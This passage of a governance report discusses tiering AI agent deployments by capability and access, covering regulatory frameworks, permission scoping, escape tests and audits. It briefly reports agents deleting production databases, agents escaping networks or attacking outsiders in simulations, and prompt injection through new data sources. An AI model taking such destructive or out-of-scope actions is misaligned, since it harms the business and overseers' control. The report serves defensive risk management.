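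### The EU Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* considers access but doesn't use a two-way table. Providers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each, they must define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, and they may also include propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. They may replace tiers with another kind of criterion only for other risks.

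Access has a larger role in the rest of the assessment. The Code's appendices, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, list affordances among the sources of systemic risk. The list includes access to tools, other AI systems, computing power and physical systems such as critical infrastructure, as well as the level of human oversight. Providers must test a model under conditions that at least match how they expect people to use it, for instance by giving it equivalent tools. They must then estimate the probability and severity of harm, and may present the result as a matrix.

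A provider can therefore find that tool access makes a model riskier and still define its tiers by capability alone. The Code lets the provider decide how much a new tool should count, so the retailer can't determine an access tier from a provider's framework.

The Code's glossary counts versions of a model with access to different tools as the same model, so A, B and C could all be one model. Providers assess the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones and those with the fewest safeguards. This should prevent a provider from testing only a harmless chat version, but the assessment is still of the model as a whole.

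A "similarly safe or safer" model can skip independent outside evaluation, but the rules for qualifying may have a gap. The model must score no higher than an already assessed model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no known differences in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. That list doesn't mention affordances. A provider could connect an existing model to a power grid without changing any of its benchmark scores.

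Other conditions should catch such a change. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased. But these conditions depend on the provider noticing that the new connection matters, whereas anyone can check a benchmark score.

### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, produced the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It has "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. The document by Tse and colleagues is a companion to version 2.0, written for open-weight models. Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published it in November 2026.

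The companion uses four dimensions to estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be: the deployment environment, the source of the threat, the model's enabling capability and society's resilience. The environment includes the field of use, the infrastructure a system depends on and the available oversight. Tse and colleagues observe that changing this environment can greatly alter the risk even if the model's capabilities stay the same. Of the frameworks discussed here, theirs comes closest to treating capability and deployment as separate inputs, but its environment dimension is broader than an access tier because it also covers users and regulation.

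Tse and colleagues' main conclusion about combining the dimensions is that developers should set more cautious capability triggers for open-weight models, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. Tse and colleagues think thresholds can be higher for closed models, because built-in safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk.

Raising a capability threshold when access is restricted is more reasonable than exempting the model entirely, because a threshold still applies. But it still assumes that the restrictions work. If the developer's weights were stolen, the threshold it had been using would turn out to have been too high.

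Test results under the framework also depend on the environment. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) reported that no model it covered had crossed the yellow line for cyber offence, and described the risk as manageable "under current deployment conditions". Both the models and those conditions have changed a great deal since. A retailer reading such a finding should check what access the testers assumed, as well as which models they tested.

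### The US military standard

The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, a safety standard from 2012, contains a two-way table for software. For most hazards, the standard combines the severity of an accident with its probability. For software, it combines severity with the degree of control that the software has over hardware, because the probability that a single software function will fail is "difficult at best" to determine and can't be based on historical data.

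The numbers in the table below determine how much analysis and testing the software needs, with 1 requiring the most.

| Software's control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts with no chance for anyone to step in safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Acts, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Issues commands that something else must complete, with backups | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
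| 4. Only informs an operator's decisions | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A score of 1 requires engineers to analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and to conduct in-depth safety tests. A score of 4 requires only safety tests, and a 5 requires no safety-specific work. The standard states that the table "is not an assessment of risk". A team uses it to decide how thoroughly to look for problems, then assesses the risk afterwards. The retailer could use its own table in the same way, so that a high tier means a deployment needs closer examination before anyone decides how dangerous it is.

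The standard suits the retailer less well in other respects. It measures severity partly in money, on a scale designed for the military. A loss of $200,000 is only "marginal", a category that runs from $100,000 to $1 million. C would score 3 if it could act with no chance for anyone to intervene, and 1 if losing the live database also cost the retailer $1 million or more. B's $200 mistakes are "negligible" and would score 4 however freely it acted. A retailer that borrowed the method would have to choose its own amounts, which the standard allows if they are approved.

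More importantly, control and severity both describe the deployment rather than the software's ability, so the standard combines two aspects of what this retailer would call access. That made sense for software that could do only what its engineers had connected it to do. But an agent that gets into another system on its own can move up a row without anyone changing the design.

The standard also sets no minimum level for harm that needs only text. It defines a "mishap" as an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, so it doesn't cover someone using a chatbot to plan an attack. Software with no control over hardware and no safety-related output scores 5, however severe the possible harm. Copying its table for deployment A would be dangerous.

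The department has been reviewing the standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a technical group found 62 gaps in it. They also noted a 2023 amendment on reducing harm to civilians and plans for a new version if the department keeps the standard.

### Cost and manipulation

Using two tiers takes more work than using one, and may give a false impression of precision. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* makes this criticism of a scheme that tracks AI systems along three axes: decision authority, process autonomy and accountability. The scheme's effectiveness depends on measuring each axis accurately and setting the right thresholds, and both are difficult. The paper also argues that organisations can't keep making a detailed, customised assessment of every agent.

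Combining the two tiers adds less work than it might seem, because a company needs to assess each model only once. Suppose the retailer grows to 50 deployments and uses four models. An access-based scheme would already require 50 access reviews, and reading four system cards brings the total to 54. Testing every deployment with every model would take 200 assessments, but the table makes most of those unnecessary. The retailer can reserve labor-intensive work, such as escape tests, for the few cells where the model's capabilities and its access make each other riskier.

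A more serious worry is that a team that dislikes its tier can manipulate two inputs instead of one. It might describe a test system as isolated when nobody has checked, or insist that its model belongs in the weaker column. How much it gains depends on the rule for combining the inputs. If the retailer multiplies two estimates, halving either one halves the result. If restricted access can exempt a deployment from a threshold, a team can avoid the model's safeguards entirely by understating its access. If the retailer takes the higher tier, understating the lower input doesn't change the result.

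The table with a floor is somewhere in between. If B's team persuaded a reviewer that B belonged in access Tier 1, the version of B that uses the stronger model would drop from Tier 3 to Tier 2. The floor would prevent a further drop, but that version would still lose its escape test, live alerts and separate keys, so the floor doesn't solve the problem.

MIL-STD-882E discourages the common tactic of leaving awkward work undone. If a team doesn't complete the analysis that a score of 1 requires, it must document the software's contribution to risk as high. A manager must then fund the missing work or make a formal case for accepting the risk. The retailer could similarly give any unknown entry in its inventory the worst score. B's team would then have a reason to find out where the package service connects, since leaving that entry blank would put B in Tier 3 anyway.

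The retailer has less protection against a developer that understates its model's abilities. Caputo and colleagues warn that competition gives AI companies a reason to cut corners, especially with their most capable and therefore riskiest systems. They expect outside auditors and government rules to reduce this problem without solving it. Using only access tiers wouldn't solve it either, because the retailer would still be running the same model and would have no estimate of what it could do beyond its permissions.

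Some companies would gain little from using the second tier. If a company uses AI only as a chat assistant with no tools, every deployment is in the lowest access tier, and the floor determines the safeguards. The table becomes useful when the company connects the model to other systems or considers replacing the model in an agent that already has access.

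## Changing a tier: narrower access, new models and who decides

A tier applies only to the model and access that somebody assessed, and the retailer will probably change both within a year. The retailer may also want a lower tier so that an agent can run with fewer checks.

### Lowering a tier by narrowing access

An access tier should fall only when the agent can reach less. Telling C to leave the customer database alone doesn't count, because its commands would still work there.

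C holds its production key during every job, even when it only has to find out why a page loads slowly. A separate service could hold the key instead, give C read-only access by default, and issue a credential for changing one table when a job requires a repair. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) similarly recommends limiting access in scope and time.

Test and production systems need separate accounts, so that production rejects test credentials. Giving them different names is not enough. In the Replit replication, the "test" database was also the live one.

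Expiry dates limit how long a stolen or forgotten key works. The key in B's repository would have been harmless if it had expired the day after the developer used it. But expiry does little to limit the damage from a fast mistake. The PocketOS agent deleted a production database in about nine seconds, and a 15-minute key lasts a hundred times as long. The retailer should therefore leave C's scores for blast radius and reversibility unchanged when it adds an expiry date.

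Splitting C in two could lower the tier of one part. A diagnostic agent that reads only server logs, with no access to customer data or a mailbox, might belong in Tier 2, while a repair agent stays in Tier 3. This works only if the diagnostic agent can't direct the repair agent. The World Economic Forum's rule for chains of agents would help by limiting each agent to actions that both its own permissions and its caller's allow. The repair agent could then change nothing when the diagnostic agent started it, so a person would have to start each repair.

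Companies often postpone this work. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Most agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named defining an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other control. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, but rarely reach that point.

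### Predicting which permissions a task needs

People don't have time to choose permissions by hand for 200 jobs a day. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) proposes that software predict them from each task's description. An agent would get a permission only if its department may hold it, the software predicts that the task needs it, and no rule forbids the combination.

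Noyan built a dataset of 600 tasks for an invented software company with six departments. An AI model wrote the tasks without seeing the list of permissions. In a separate step, a model labelled each task with the fewest permissions it needed, from a list of 15, such as reading a database or emailing outsiders. A human review of 60 tasks largely supported the labels.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), the predictor is RoBERTa-large, a small language model trained on 500 of the tasks and tested on the other 100. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples. Before running the experiments, Noyan decided that a predictor fit for real use must leave fewer than 10% of tasks without a permission they needed and have a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions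 that tasks needed, averaged here across the types of permission.

| Predictor and setting | Tasks denied a needed permission | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| **Noyan's standard** | **under 10%** | **at least 0.90** |
| RoBERTa, strictest | 27% | 0.941 |
| RoBERTa, recommended | 21% | 0.915 |
| RoBERTa, with a fixed list for outside email | 18% | 0.940 |
| RoBERTa, most permissive | 16% | 0.832 |
| Haiku, strictest | 22% | 0.895 |
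| Haiku, standard setting | 11% | 0.842 |
| Haiku, most permissive | 10% | 0.697 |

No setting met both conditions. At the recommended setting, B would lack a needed permission in about 42 of its 200 daily jobs. Someone would have to handle the resulting permission requests, and might soon approve them all without checking them.

The security benefit was still large. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so an agent holding all 15 scored 31. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of that total, and adding the predictor raised this to 84.4%. These percentages also count the removal of permissions that a task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The amount of unnecessary permission left is a fairer measure of quality. With the predictor alone, the average task kept permissions worth 4.89 points, of which only 0.53 were unnecessary.

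Reading the database accounted for about a third of the weighted excess. Noyan attributes this more to the permission than to the predictor, because the permission covers both harmless and sensitive records. The retailer could offer separate permissions for the product catalogue and customer records, which would help even without a predictor.

These results are weak evidence about C. The invented company never lets agents write to a database, so the experiment didn't include the permission that makes C most dangerous. Every test task was also legitimate, and Noyan acknowledges that an attacker who can alter the task description may get the predictor to grant more permissions. With only 100 test tasks, Haiku's 11% is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 19%.

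The retailer could start by running a predictor in what Noyan calls observe-only mode, which logs the permissions it would have withheld but leaves them in place. The log would show which permissions C rarely needs. C's tier shouldn't fall until the retailer removes those permissions.

### When to classify again

Each of the following changes can make a tier wrong.

| Change | Why the old tier may be wrong | What to check |
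|---|---|---|
| A new tool | It may complete a dangerous combination | Everything its credential opens, alone and with existing tools |
| A new data source | It may bring in private data or outsiders' instructions | Who can write to it, and where the agent could send its contents |
| A new model with the same permissions | It may reach further or make different mistakes | The system card, the escape test and the model's floor |
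| A link to another agent | Each can use the other's access | The pooled access of both, and who may give orders |
| A removed approval step | Mistakes take effect before anyone sees them | Whether anyone can undo the actions |
| An incident or near miss | An assumption behind the tier has failed | The entry or test that should have caught it |

A new data source is easy to overlook because the agent's tools stay the same. In an example from Cuneo and colleagues, a fictional banking assistant will start reading bills from another supplier. Before it can use the new source, the bank must repeat its checks on the source's origin, hidden instructions, privacy and answer quality. The bank doesn't have to assess everything again, and can reuse its evidence about payment approvals if payments still follow the same route.

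Reducing access should be quicker than increasing it. Cuneo and colleagues allow a protective response to narrow or suspend an agent's activity but require a new decision before any expansion. At the retailer, whoever is on call should be able to remove C's write access in the middle of the night, but not grant C more access.

### How quickly a judgement about the model ages

A model upgrade is the change most likely to escape notice, because every line of the access inventory can stay the same. METR's latest estimates show how much a model's capabilities can change between reviews. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are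 doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12 ÷ 3.6)). If a retailer reviewed its tiers every January and always used the newest model, by December it could be relying on an escape test of a model with a time horizon a tenth as long as the current model's. Reviewing every six months would reduce the gap to about threefold, and every three months to less than twofold.

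The trend is more certain than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Ordinary work may also be changing more slowly than the tests suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that agents do substantially worse when graders judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.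 But even if the true doubling time were twice as long, horizons would triple in a year.

A longer time horizon doesn't by itself make an agent more dangerous. It doesn't measure whether the agent can escape a network or how inclined it is to try, and in AISI's simulations Claude Mythos 5.1 attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5. Evaluators should repeat the tests as time horizons grow, but the trend doesn't justify raising every tier automatically.

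A model also doesn't improve while the retailer leaves it alone. The January test still applies in December if C is running the same version with the same tools and instructions. The retailer should keep C on a fixed version and turn off automatic upgrades, so that the model changes only when someone decides to change it. C still needs periodic review, because attackers will have better models even if the retailer doesn't. AISI admitted after its August incident that it hadn't revisited its agents' internet access in time.

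### Replacing the model in deployment C

Suppose the retailer wants to switch C from the weaker of the two models in the combined table to the stronger one. C would stay in Tier 3, so a reviewer who looked only at the tier would miss the extra safeguards the table requires for the stronger model.

The retailer should first compare C's settings before and after the switch. A new model may come with its own web search or longer memory, in which case C's permissions have changed. The retailer should also check C's helpers, which may still be running on the old model or may have switched without anyone intending it.

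It should then check what the new system card reports about prompt injection, out-of-scope behaviour and attempts to get past network limits, and repeat its escape test. It can also run both models on copies of old jobs with known hazards added, such as a clean-up script set to delete the only backup.

Small tests of this kind can mislead. Suppose the old model causes harm in 6 of 30 sessions and the new one in 2. Even if both models had the same underlying rate of harm, a difference at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time. The result is good enough to continue with the switch, but not to justify removing an approval step.

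For the first few weeks, the new model could diagnose problems with read-only access while staff make the changes. The World Economic Forum recommends cautious settings like these for initial releases, and granting more authority only after evidence from real operation. If the new model does well, C can regain write access but remains in Tier 3.

### Who knows what, and who decides

The retailer can't do all of this alone, because it's the developer that knows how the model was trained, how it behaved without filters, and which tests it failed. The retailer knows which systems its credentials can access, whether the backups work, and how carefully staff check requests. A developer that hosts the model may see C request a database record, but it can't tell from the request what else the credential would allow.

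Both may lack some of the facts. PocketOS's hosting company determined what the token used by PocketOS's agent could do, so a deployer should also ask its suppliers what their credentials allow.

The World Economic Forum proposes that developers and deployers write one authorisation record together for each deployment. Developers contribute the model version, known limitations, supported tools and safety assumptions. Deployers add the agent's job, its permissions and the actions that need a check. For the retailer, the most useful addition would be a promise from the developer to give notice before changing the model or its filters.

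Only the retailer can combine this information into a tier for C. The World Economic Forum gives that decision to an accountable risk owner who is not the person running the deployment, and requires both to approve its release. The separation matters because the operations team benefits directly from a lower tier. Nandakumara would make the business leader who approved the use responsible for the outcome, and the security chief responsible for what the agent can access and how quickly someone can stop it.

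### What the law asks of each

American state laws on the most capable models place their duties on developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) summarises the laws in New York, California and Illinois. The audit requirement in the table comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

| Law | Who has duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
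| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |
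| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Providers manage risks, document the system and assess it before sale; deployers follow the instructions, oversee it and keep logs | Originally August 2, 2026 |

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to its own use.

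None of the three state laws would require the retailer to assess C's access. But they will give the retailer better documents, and the Illinois audits should eventually provide some assurance that developers follow their frameworks.

The EU's high-risk rules apply to deployers, but they classify a system mainly by its intended purpose rather than its capability or access. C can delete the whole shop, but it probably isn't high-risk, because running a shop's servers isn't likely to be a listed use. If the retailer began using A to rank job applicants, A could become high-risk without any new tool or model, and the retailer could also take on the provider's duties. A new purpose should therefore trigger a legal review even when both tiers stay the same.

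### When a government withdraws a model

Governments can also act on a model directly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer.

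The concern was about capability. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model find and potentially exploit software flaws, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). A customer's limits on its own agents wouldn't stop someone else from using that method, so acting on the model made some sense. But the order made no allowance for what each deployment could access, so a chat assistant without tools lost its model along with agents that ran live systems.

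The government lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 became widely available again, while Mythos 5 returned only for US organisations that the government had approved. That arrangement treats users differently, but it still doesn't take into account what their agents can access.

If the retailer had been using Fable 5, it would have had to replace the model in A, B and C at once. Staff who need the shop running again by the evening are unlikely to repeat an escape test. The retailer should choose a fallback model in advance, assess it in each deployment, and keep a way to run the shop without C.

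### An auditor's checklist

An auditor should ask for evidence about the deployment that is running now, which may differ from the one that the retailer approved.

| Document to request | Test to run | Sign that the tier is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System card and assessment for the exact model version | Compare the version with the one in today's logs | The logs show a model that nobody assessed |
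| Access inventory | Look up or safely try what each credential opens; search for stray keys | A key opens something not on the list, or unknown entries have low scores |
| Escape test results | Repeat the test on a copy without real keys | The last test came before a change of model or network |
| Map of tools, data and linked agents | Trace outsiders' text to private data and outgoing messages | Reviewers scored agents separately although they share work |
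| Approval rules | Add some harmless test requests that staff should refuse | Staff approve nearly everything, or approve it within seconds |
| Recovery plan | Stop the agent, withdraw its key and restore a backup | Nobody has tried this, or the agent's key can delete the backup |
| Filter settings | Send prohibited requests to every deployment, including A | Someone turned the filters off because the agent has few tools |
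| Change log and signed decisions | Match each change to a reassessment | The tier fell but access didn't, or the team that wanted the lower tier approved it alone |
| Action logs | Reconstruct one serious action from request to result | The only account of what happened is the agent's own |

The last test may be the hardest to pass. In the survey Zorz describes, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

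The auditor can give each safeguard one of four ratings from Cuneo and colleagues: sufficient, partially sufficient, absent, or not yet demonstrated. The last rating is useful when a company owns a good testing tool but has never used it on this agent. Likewise, a clean incident record counts as evidence only if the company would have detected a failure.

An auditor with time for only one test should check the deployment's credentials, because looking up what each one gives access to is quick, and a single unexpected credential can change the tier.
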